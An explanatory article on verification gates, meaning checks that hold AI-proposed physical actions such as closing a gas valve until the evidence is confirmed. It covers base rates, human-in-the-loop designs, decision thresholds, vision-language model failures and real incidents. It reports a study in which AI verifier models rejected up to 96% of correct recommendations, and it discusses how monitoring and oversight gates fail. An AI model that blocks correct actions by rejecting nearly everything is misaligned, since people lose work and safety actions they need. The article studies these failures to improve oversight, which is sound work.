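# Verification and human review of high-stakes AI actions based on sensor data

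## What a verification gate is

A verification gate is a step in an automated system that holds an action until the evidence for it has passed a check. It matters most where software acts on sensor data, such as a driverless car that brakes or drives on based on its cameras and radar, or a hospital system that recalls a patient based on a scan. If the reading is wrong and nothing checks it before the system acts, the action is likely to be wrong too.

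Industrial plants linked sensors to actions long before machine learning. *Functional safety*, a guidance page from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, describes safety instrumented systems, in which sensors and logic detect a dangerous condition and then move a "final element", such as a valve, to reach a safe state. Alarm systems only notify an operator, who takes the corrective action. The logic in such systems is often just a fixed limit, such as a pressure above which a valve closes.

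A trained model can now replace that fixed limit. According to Water Online's *Adding AI Detection To CCTV At Water And Wastewater Sites*, many water utilities are being offered AI detection for their existing cameras. Governments are wary of also letting such software control equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises plant operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved in the decision. It adds that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants.

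### One alert, from camera to valve

Suppose an infrared camera monitors a row of pumps that move flammable gas through a chemical plant. Software connected to the camera can report a leak and can close the valve that feeds the line.

The chain begins with the sensor, here the camera. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Aware and Content-Adaptive Infrared Gas Leak Detection for Industrial Safety Monitoring*, explain that a plant might want an infrared camera because it can show a plume from a distance, while most fixed gas sensors measure at a single point and so cover little space. But plumes in the images are faint and half transparent, with no firm edge. On one set of infrared images, the detector that Li and colleagues built reached an average precision of 84.3% when a rough overlap with the true plume was enough. This measure combines how many plumes a detector finds with how many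 of its reports are right. It fell to 29.8% when the scoring also demanded closer overlaps.

In the next step, interpretation, a model turns the image into a statement such as "leak at pump 4, confidence 87%". In *LangGas* (2025), for example, software first picks out everything that moves against the background, including people, cars and birds as well as gas. It then passes the result to a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. Such models usually answer in text, but this one draws boxes around what it finds. The researchers told the model to look for "white steam" because such models learn mostly from ordinary photographs, where gas is invisible, and a leak in infrared looks much like steam in a photograph. A harmless jet of steam is therefore a likely source of error.

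The software proposes closing the valve based on this statement. The proposed action is separate from the statement, since the same report of a leak could equally justify sending a worker to pump 4 with a handheld gas detector.

The trigger is the rule that decides whether an action goes to a check. At the plant, it might exempt log entries but send every valve closure to a check. Designers of software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, use similar rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design in which searches run without a gate, the agent notifies the user about recoverable steps such as changing a file, and deletions and payments are blocked until someone approves them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run freely until a risk signal appears, such as confidence below a threshold.

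The verifier is the sensor, fixed rule, model or person that does the checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates mechanical gates, which block an action until some condition holds, from attentional gates, which present evidence to a person and require a decision. If the valve stays open until a gas sensor beside pump 4 also passes its limit, the gate is mechanical. If an operator watches ten seconds of video and presses a button, the gate is attentional. An attentional gate works only if the operator can get the necessary evidence before the action takes effect. Otherwise, the approval step may only record that someone clicked. The book describes its support for human gates as "directional", not strong.

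The verifier outputs a verdict, which approves or rejects the action. The system also needs a safe fallback, which is a rule for what it does while a verdict is pending or if the verifier fails to reach one. For example, the plant might slow the pumps and sound a local alarm. CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control.

The last stage is execution, when the command reaches the valve. Mistakes can occur here too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises testers to follow an action to its effect, and to check whether a rejection blocks every path and whether a changed action needs a new approval. If an operator rejects a valve closure and a second controller then sends the same command, the gate in the plant's design has not blocked the command.

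### Errors of the detector and errors of the gate

A detector, here the camera and its model together, can report a hazard that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a miss). *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a study for the US nuclear regulator, describes the reliability of an alarm system in terms of these two errors. Li and colleagues note that a missed plume may delay the emergency response, while too many false alarms add inspections and reduce operators' trust.

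A gate can make two kinds of error. It can approve a wrong action, such as closing the valve on a false alarm, or block a right one, so that a leak the camera detected continues. It cannot correct a missed leak, because a leak that raises no alert produces no proposed action for the verifier to check. A gate placed after the alert can therefore reduce the number of false alarms that lead to action, but it may also reduce, and cannot increase, the number of real leaks that do.

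Counting only the errors a verifier catches can hide the harm it does by blocking correct actions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured missed faults and wrongful rejections separately. Five language models checked an assistant's recommendations on 19 tasks, such as finding a French restaurant that met several requirements. Half of the recommendations were correct and half broke one requirement, and a customer review that exposed the fault was always on the screen. The models caught between 99% and 100% of the planted faults, but the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. That share rose to 96% as the assistant's account of its own work grew more detailed. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, those whose developers publish the trained parameters. The rates for the two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely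 changed. These percentages come from text tasks and do not carry over to cameras, but a verifier that checks camera data could also catch nearly every error by rejecting nearly everything.

### Why most alerts can be false

A gate's workload depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the hazard is really present. Suppose 10 of 10,000 camera readings show a real leak. The detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 readings.

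| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No leak | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of about 109 alerts are real, or roughly one in twelve, although the detector finds 90% of leaks and clears 99% of harmless readings. With one reading a minute, the 10,000 readings take about a week, and the control room receives some 16 alerts a day. (The count treats each reading as a separate case. A leak that lasted would show up in many readings in a row.)

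Bayes' rule gives the same result for any detector. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of real hazards that the detector catches and f for the share of harmless cases that it flags. Then

share of alerts that are real = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

With b = 0.001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the answer is about 8%. When b is very small, there are so many harmless cases that even a small f produces far more false alerts than real ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which applies the point to cameras that look for damage in structures, warns that people tend to assume an alert from a seemingly accurate system is probably real.

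Catching all 10 leaks would hardly help, because the plant would still have only 10 real alerts among about 110. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, as Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 about software that watches computer networks for intruders. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still flagged around one harmless case in a hundred, with a rare exception at one in a thousand. At the lower rate, the plant would get 9 real alerts and 10 false ones. For leak detection, Zhao, Pang and Du (2025) note in *JVLGS* that many video frames contain no leak, and they add a processing step to suppress false positives.

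A gate can reduce unnecessary valve closures by requiring a check of each alert before the valve closes. Suppose an operator checks all 109 alerts, approves 8 of the 9 real ones and wrongly approves 10 of the 100 false ones. The valve now closes 18 times instead of 109. Two leaks continue because the camera system never reported one and the operator dismissed the other. A real verifier's accuracy depends partly on whether the steam that caused the model's errors also misleads the verifier.

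### What happens if nobody answers

People describe the human's role in a gate in terms of a loop. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the usual meanings. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for a person. With a human on the loop, it works on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, also called full autonomy, nobody can intervene.

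A practical way to tell these arrangements apart is to check what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the operator is away from the desk when the alert for pump 4 arrives. If the operator is in the loop, the valve stays open because closing it requires approval. If the operator is on the loop, the valve closes once the time for an objection runs out. Under full autonomy, the valve closes at once without consulting the operator. Singh (2025) gives a military example of an operator in the loop. In the semi-automatic mode of Patriot, a US missile defense system, the system will not fire unless the operator authorizes the engagement. A gate that lets the action through after sixty seconds without a reply puts the operator on the loop, even if the screen shows an "Approve" button.

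Labels are less reliable than the test. O'Hara and Higgins list a level called "operation by exception", which sounds like a human on the loop, but it still requires operators to approve critical decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces part of the confusion to history. In aviation the human in the loop prevents unintended harm, in debates on autonomous weapons the human authorizes consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses can also serve as training material. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues that the image suited simple, linear systems and is no longer useful. That may be right for a whole plant or a whole weapon, but for a single action there is still a definite answer to what happens if the human says nothing. Scharre and Horowitz also insist that autonomy belongs to particular functions, not whole machines.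 For example, a plant can log temperatures with no human involved and still require approval for every valve operation.

### How physical actions differ from text

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* offers three responses when a user does not reply in time: send the request again, take a safe default, or abort. All three are usually tolerable when a software agent is waiting to change a file, because the file stays as it is. But when a system is waiting for approval to shut off gas, the gas keeps flowing.

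Unlike text, sensor data goes out of date while a person reviews it. An operator who takes a minute to approve a closure is relying on data that is a minute old. CISA has a related concern. It urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

Physical actions are also harder to undo than software actions. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a ruptured pipe can't be restored that way. Some software steps, such as payments, are irreversible too.

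The operator also needs something to check the model's output against. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the review that settled the question was always on the screen. At the plant, the operator may see only the same gray smudge that the model received, and a short release may have dispersed before anyone reaches the pump with an instrument. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, successful monitoring depends on cues that a person can observe in time. A gate that shows the operator only the original image adds a second opinion but no new evidence.

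Finally, stopping can also do harm. On June 10, 1999, a valve closed on a gasoline pipeline in Washington State and blocked the flow. Post Alley's *The Swiss Cheese Scenario* (2024) reports that the pressure rose within minutes from 215 pounds per square inch to nearly 1,500. The pipe ruptured upstream, in Bellingham, and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline, which caught fire about 90 minutes later. Three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2002) listed several failures in its probable cause, including earlier excavation damage and poor inspection, and judged that an undamaged pipe would probably have held. But it also faulted the company for not correcting the conditions that had repeatedly made the valve close unintentionally. The control computers had also stopped responding, so the pipeline controller could not start the extra pumps that would have relieved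 the pressure.

Even an orderly stop carries risk. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, calls startups and shutdowns "significantly more hazardous" than normal operation. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) cites a study of oil refining in which half of all process safety incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The designers of the plant's gate therefore cannot assume that a closed valve is the safe fallback. They have to work out what the pressure behind the valve will do on each line.

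## How decisions from sensors go wrong

The alert for pump 4 can be wrong for four reasons. The camera may be faulty, the model may misread a good picture, the picture may show another pump or an earlier hour, or someone may have forged it. A check that catches one of these problems can miss the others.

| Source of error | Example at the plant | Checks that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or drifting sensor | A failing camera shows a pale smear over pump 4 | A sensor of another kind, or a test against a known reference |
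| Good picture, misread | The camera shows steam and the model reports gas | A gas sensor, or a reader with different weaknesses, such as a person |
| Correct picture from the wrong time or place | The picture shows pump 3, or pump 4 an hour ago | A fixed rule that compares time stamps and camera identifiers |
| Forged or tampered input | Someone substitutes a picture of a leak | Proof of the picture's origin, or evidence from a separate channel |

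A cheaper check would be to show the model the same picture again and ask whether it is sure. This can help if the first answer was a slip, but it cannot repair a bad picture. Information theory makes the limit exact. Write L for whether gas is leaking, P for the picture and A₁ to Aₙ for the model's answers. The answers depend on the leak only through the picture, so

I(L; A₁, …, Aₙ) ≤ I(L; P).

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If dirt on the lens makes the picture look the same with and without a leak, the right-hand side is zero, and even a thousand answers provide no information about the pipe.

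### A sensor that reads wrong

On November 24, 2025, the medical device company Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors could show blood sugar as lower than it was. People with diabetes wear these sensors and use the readings to decide on treatment. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, false low readings over a long period may lead someone to eat too many carbohydrates, or to skip or delay insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, though these reports don't prove that the sensors caused each one. Epocrates' *Abbott flags risk of inaccurate low glucose readings* (2025) reported that the warning covered about 3 million sensors. Abbott believed that roughly half of them had already expired or been used.

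The fault could produce both kinds of detector error. A false low reading is a false alarm for low blood sugar, and it can also hide dangerously high blood sugar. Checking the phone again would only show the same number. The FDA notice advises patients to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. The meter takes its own measurement, so it can expose the error. A second sensor of the same model might not expose it, because the notice identifies the affected sensors by production lot, and two sensors from the same lot could both read low.

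This advice doesn't help when a reading is wrong but plausible, because the patient has no reason to check it with the meter, and Abbott designed these sensors to replace routine blood tests. Some patients also connect the sensor to a device that delivers insulin, so a false reading could affect a dose before anyone questions it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness, because its flight software could act on data from a single faulty sensor.

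### A good picture misread

Vision-language models still make mistakes on clear pictures that most people read easily. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions are in 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved the original. More than half of the questions include a picture. Each model answered every question six times.

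The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which a model passes a group of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

When a group passes only if all 16 answers are correct, small error rates add up, but the pass rate also helps show how the errors are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of the groups (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It actually passed 92.4%, because its errors clustered on the same few questions.

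That clustering limits how much a second try can help. With four tries at a question, Astra got at least one answer right 97.9% of the time, only 0.1 percentage points more than with one try, so even a perfect judge choosing among the four answers would have gained almost nothing. A weaker model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, improved more, from 68.7% with one try to 83.6% with four. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

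A language model that sorted the wrong answers classified 73% of them as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden objects repeatedly caused errors, which is relevant to a plant where pipes run in front of pumps.

When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its pass rate on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while its pass rate on groups of mathematical and algorithmic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Telling a verifier to reason longer about a smudge in an image of pump 4 may therefore produce a longer explanation of the same mistake.

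In the larger pool of questions from which the researchers selected the final set, human raters did best on vision (84% correct) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%), while the models were strongest on mathematics and weakest on vision. This is a reason to have a person verify images, at least those of everyday scenes. Infrared images of gas are less familiar, and an operator may need training to read them.

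The error rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only original questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. This makes the set harder for models than a random sample of simple pictures. But models also performed poorly on another set, *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions about pictures. Its developers designed the questions, which cover tasks from reading text to visual tracking, to be easy for people.

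### Confident answers that ignore the picture

Sometimes the model has the relevant visual information but barely uses it. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six open-weight models by blurring the part of a picture that a question was about. If the question was whether the picture contained a spoon, software located the spoon and blurred it. Zhang then compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words before and after the change:

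sensitivity = KL(probabilities with the clear picture ‖ probabilities with the blurred picture).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It stayed below 0.05 in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the test, so the blur had almost no effect on the output in those cases. The models still used the pictures to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for one model, the divergence stayed below 0.05 in only 6% of cases.

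To find where the information was lost, Zhang examined the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers for the language part to use. In 83 cases where blurring had little effect, a simple classifier used these numbers to detect whether the picture was blurred with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of these cases, so the encoder's output contained information about the blur that rarely affected the answer.

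An answer that stays the same despite the blur can still be correct, since a spoon is easy to guess from a set table. On one test of whether objects were present, a model made errors in 10.5% of the cases where it was least sensitive to the blur and in none of those where it was most sensitive. On another test, the pattern reversed, and the error rate was 15% in the least sensitive cases and 25% in the most sensitive. Some of the wrong answers had confidence above 99%, so a review trigger based on low confidence would have missed them.

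The plant's engineers could use the same method by blurring the area around pump 4 and running the model again to see whether it still reports a leak there. If it does, the operator has a reason to distrust the alert, provided the engineers have first shown on their own images that such insensitivity is associated with errors. The test provides information about the model but no evidence of whether the pipe is leaking. Zhang also found that different models tended to be insensitive on the same pictures, which matters if one model is used to check another.

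### Failing to see and failing to know

A model can also see a picture correctly but lack a fact it needs to interpret it. At the plant, it might see a white plume clearly without knowing that pump 4 vents steam every morning. A maintenance schedule would help the model interpret the plume, but a sharper camera would not.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures in four open-weight models. They used nearly 7,000 questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. To test recognition, they gave the model the correct name and three wrong ones, asking each time whether the picture showed that thing. A model passed only if it answered yes to the correct name and no to the others. If it passed but had answered the original question wrong, the researchers put the name into the question and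 asked again. A correct answer meant the model knew the fact but had not recalled it from the picture, while another wrong answer suggested it did not know the fact.

Missing facts were usually the most common problem. They accounted for 51% to 64% of all cases on plants and animals, while failed recognition accounted for 6% to 26%. In the other set, missing facts accounted for 37% to 38% and failed recognition for 9% to 23%.

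Vo and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict the type of failure from the model's internal signals, before it answered. Depending on the prediction, they gave the model a repaired picture, the name of the object, a reworded question or relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, but much of this gain probably came from GPT-5, a stronger model that supplied the names and facts. The classifiers were barely better than chance at distinguishing facts the model had not learned from facts it had failed to recall.

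The repaired pictures are a poor model for a safety check because GPT-5 generated them, and the researchers had degraded the originals artificially. A generated picture of pump 4 could look sharp and still contain details that the camera never recorded. If the camera's picture is too blurred to show a leak, the plant needs a new measurement.

### The wrong picture

A camera feed can freeze and show the model a pump as it was an hour ago. A technician can also connect two cameras the wrong way round. In both cases, the model can read a genuine picture correctly and still send the wrong valve command.

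Vision-language models often fail to notice such problems, or even that a picture is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on visual questions in 20 categories, with the pictures removed. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures, which the paper calls mirages, more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than not, including heart attacks and skin cancer. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarm instead of an error message.

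Models that behave this way can still score well on benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks when given no images. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier uses the camera's images.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. They prove that, under the standard training objective, the best model that ignores pictures does worse than the best model that uses them by exactly

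I(A; V | Q),

the information that the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question "Is gas leaking?" nearly always came with a picture of a leak, a model could say yes without looking and lose almost nothing. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the model never learns what to do with one.

Ahmed and colleagues added such pictures to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer. Across ten models, the share of blank or wrong pictures that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining errors mostly involved a wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. But the training also led one model, which the researchers trained four times, to refuse between 3.5% and 25% of valid pictures. In a gate, each of those refusals could delay a correct action.

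Another option is to check whether the picture fits the question before releasing an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models and 19,004 pairs of pictures and questions. The picture fit the question in a quarter of the pairs. The rest had a black picture, a picture from an unrelated field or a wrong picture from the same field. With ordinary instructions, the models gave confident answers to unsuitable pictures in 57.3% to 75.0% of all pairs, out of a possible 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it still gave confident answers to about three quarters of the unsuitable pairs. These figures may be somewhat high, because the judge looked only for signs of uncertainty and could have counted an accurate description of the wrong picture as this kind of error.

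The researchers' detector uses a separate image model to measure how well parts of the picture match the words of the question. It reduced the rate to 7.5%, so about one in ten unsuitable pictures still got through. Adding other signals lowered the rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

Miah and colleagues also tested whether repeated questions would reveal an unsuitable picture. They scored each method by how often it ranked a suitable picture above an unsuitable one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Rephrasing the question and comparing the answers scored 0.55. Measuring the disagreement among 11 answers scored 0.61 or 0.64, depending on the measure. The full detector scored 0.92. A model that invents a picture can invent much the same one each time, so its answers agree.

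Asking a different question worked better for some models. Instructing Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank before answering cut its mirage rate from 57.3% to 11.5%. Llama 3.2, a weaker model, improved only from 74.7% to 59.6%. This can work because a mismatch is sometimes visible in the picture itself, but an hour-old picture of pump 4 may look exactly like a current one. Even the researchers' measure of fit did no better than chance at identifying the wrong chest X-ray in one large set.

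A fixed rule is more suitable for a plant. Before the model's report can close a valve, the rule checks that the picture is only a few seconds old and came from the camera assigned to pump 4. The rule does not need to interpret the picture, but it depends on accurate clocks and labels. If a technician has swapped the labels along with the cables, the wrong picture will pass, and someone will have to compare each camera's view with the pump itself to find the mistake.

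### A forged picture

On the night of December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook parts of northwest England. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reported that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, delaying 32 services. According to the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), the engineers found the bridge intact, and the picture's exact origin remained unverified, though people suspected that AI had generated it.

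People decided to stop the trains, but an automated system that accepts pictures from outside would face the same problem. A model could have correctly read the picture as showing a broken bridge and still have been wrong about the real bridge. An inspection of the bridge settled the matter, which a closer look at the picture might not have done.

Rail minister Lord Hendy described the procedure in a written answer to Parliament, published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases, its teams can slow or stop trains and send staff to inspect, while checking the report against train drivers' accounts, CCTV and structural monitoring systems. These sources do not depend on the picture, so a forger would have to falsify their evidence separately. Stopping the trains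 was also a reasonable fallback, because a 90-minute delay does far less harm than a train running onto a broken bridge.

A plant can protect its own cameras more directly by having each camera digitally sign its pictures, which lets the receiving system detect later changes. The signature does not prove that the lens was clean or that the model read the scene correctly. It would not have settled the Lancaster case either, because a passerby's genuine photograph of a damaged bridge would probably have been unsigned. A railway that ignored every unsigned picture would avoid some hoaxes but miss some real warnings.

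## Deciding which actions need a check

When the camera system reports a leak at pump 4, the plant can close the valve at once, ignore the report, or check it first and close the valve only if the check confirms the leak. The best choice depends on how likely the leak is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the leak is real. Closing the valve without a leak causes a loss of A, and leaving it open during a leak causes a loss of M. Both losses are measured against the right decision, which counts as zero. The check confirms a share s of real leaks and wrongly confirms a share f of false alarms, and each check adds a loss of c.

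| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act at once | (1 − p)A |
| Ignore | pM |
| Check first | p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fA + c |

The first part of the last formula covers real leaks that the check rejects, and the second covers false ones that it approves.

Suppose a needless closure causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed leak causes a loss of 20. The check confirms 95% of real leaks and 5% of false alarms, and running it adds a loss of 0.02.

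| Probability of a leak | Act at once | Ignore | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.089 |
| 8% | 0.92 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.545 |

At p = 2%, checking costs less than a quarter as much as ignoring the report. At p = 50%, it costs slightly more than closing the valve at once, so the check is no longer worthwhile. The middle row represents the plant's typical alert, since only about one in twelve is real. The software may display 87% confidence for such an alert, but that figure is not p, the probability that the alert is real.

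### When a check can change the decision

If no check is available, the plant should close the valve when p is above A/(A + M), which is 4.8% here. Wu, Beck and Heaton (2012), in *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications*, give the same formula for acting on an earthquake warning. Physicians use it too, to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. As de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain, a diagnostic test splits this single threshold into two:

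lower limit = (fA + c) / (sM + fA)

upper limit = ((1 − f)A − c) / ((1 − s)M + (1 − f)A).

Doing nothing is cheapest below the lower limit (0.37% in the plant example), and acting without testing is cheapest above the upper limit (48%).

The plant should skip the check when p is 50%, because finding no leak wouldn't change the decision. The check misses one leak in twenty, so the probability of a leak would still be 5%, which is above the 4.8% at which the plant should close the valve. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, an article on a rapid tuberculosis test, similarly recommends treating without the test if a negative result would leave the probability above the treatment threshold. If the check confirmed 99% of real leaks, it would be useful for p up to 81% instead of 48%.

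Because of the lower limit, the plant should not check every camera reading. Only one reading in a thousand shows a real leak, and a positive check would raise the probability of a leak to 1.9%, which is too low to justify closing the valve.

Decision theorists call the benefit of a check its value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this as the amount by which a signal could reduce the expected loss if people used it optimally, and warns that they may not. At p = 2%, the check could reduce the expected loss by 0.33 units and adds only 0.02. But as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows, information has no positive value if it doesn't change the decision-maker's beliefs, the actions available to them, or the value of their options. For example, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues,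 2013) reports that earlier studies found health workers still treated patients for malaria after a negative test. Similarly, if the plant's operators would close the valve whatever the gas sensor reads, waiting for the reading only wastes time.

### The cost of waiting

These figures assume that the check is instant. Now suppose that waiting for it adds a cost of d for each real leak. The cost of checking rises by pd, so at p = 2% it equals the cost of ignoring the report when

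0.089 + 0.02d = 0.40, or d ≈ 15.5.

The plant can therefore tolerate a delay that does about three quarters as much harm as missing the leak. For the typical alert, with an 8% chance of a leak, the best alternative is to close the valve at once, and the break-even falls to about 9.3. When the chance of a leak is above 4.8% in this example, closing the valve at once is better than ignoring the report, so the plant should accept less delay as the probability rises.

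The US National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) compares valves that close automatically with valves that a controller closes remotely. Requiring a controller's decision can prevent costly, unnecessary shutdowns, but it can also slow the response. On July 25, 2010, a crude oil pipeline ruptured in Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded, but the controllers attributed them to a planned shutdown and restarted the line twice. The restarts accounted for about 80% of the roughly 20,000 barrels that escaped. The control center began closing the valves about 17 hours after the rupture. The National Academies report that the closure took about five minutes once the staff had confirmed what had happened.

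A year later, a pipeline failed at the Yellowstone River in Montana. Controllers shut down the pumps within 10 minutes of the alarms, but they spent another 46 minutes analyzing data before they closed the valve just upstream of the river. Oil drained into the water in the meantime.

Earthquake warnings may leave no time for human review. Wu and colleagues estimate that warnings usually last from a few seconds to about a minute, and expect human intervention to use up too much of that time. Waiting for better data also shortens the warning. In PreventionWeb's *Early earthquake warning! New study examines safety potentials and limits*, the seismologist Elizabeth Cochran estimates that San Francisco could get up to about 48 seconds of warning from an early alert, but only 8 seconds if the system waited until it expected very strong shaking. Wu's doctoral thesis treats this as a value-of-information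 problem, in which an automatic system should delay only if the expected gain in certainty is worth the lost time.

A fast automatic check may still fit into those seconds, but it can fail. On December 4, 2025, the US ShakeAlert system warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the error to false readings from several stations, three of which had communication faults. The system's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. The agency is improving them, but it still requires extremely rapid alerts, which leaves no time for a slow review.

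### When doing nothing is the danger

If the delay causes a loss of at least sM, checking is worse than ignoring the hazard, however probable the hazard is, because too little can still be saved once the check is complete. The choice is then between acting at once and ignoring the hazard.

Emergency braking shows how a check can delay an urgent action. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her tracking history with each change, so it did not predict her path correctly. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay its designers called "action suppression", to verify the hazard and calculate another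 path, or to let the human operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down.

With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Immediate braking could still have slowed it, but Uber had not yet designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

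Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since sudden braking can also cause a crash. But the check delayed braking when there was little time left to avoid a collision. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. The car should then brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.1%. If that produces too many needless stops, the designers need a better detector or an earlier response. For example, the car could slow gently before it has identified an object, which would give both the software and the operator more time to respond.

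For actions like this, the designers can require a check on the decision not to act. At a plant, an operator might be allowed to stop a pump without confirmation but need it to silence a gas alarm or restart the pump. In Marshall, a check on the shutdown would not have helped, but a reliable check on the restarts could have prevented most of the spill.

### Actions that people can undo

Acting at once also makes sense when a mistake is easy to reverse, because A is then small. *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network* (2021) examines this for trains in the San Francisco Bay Area, using 1,000 years of simulated earthquakes. In one version, every train brakes when the expected shaking anywhere on the network exceeds a third of the level that might damage the track. This would happen about once a year, and 78% of the alerts would be precautionary. Stopping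 at once is still cheaper on average than ignoring the alerts if running onto damaged track costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a needless stop (0.78/0.22). The check can then come after the action, with staff inspecting the track while the trains are stopped.

An action can also provide information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this in its calculation for software assistants, which can learn what a user wanted if the user can correct a wrong action. The plant could slow pump 4 and watch whether the plume shrinks. This would prevent some of the harm from a real leak and help show whether the alert was right.

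But reopening a valve may not undo the damage from closing it, as the Bellingham rupture showed. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, notes that accidental closures can also cut off customers. The National Academies describe surge tanks and pressure relief systems that limit the pressure surge from a sudden closure. Such equipment lowers A, which reduces the need for a check before the valve closes.

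### Harm to people outside the plant

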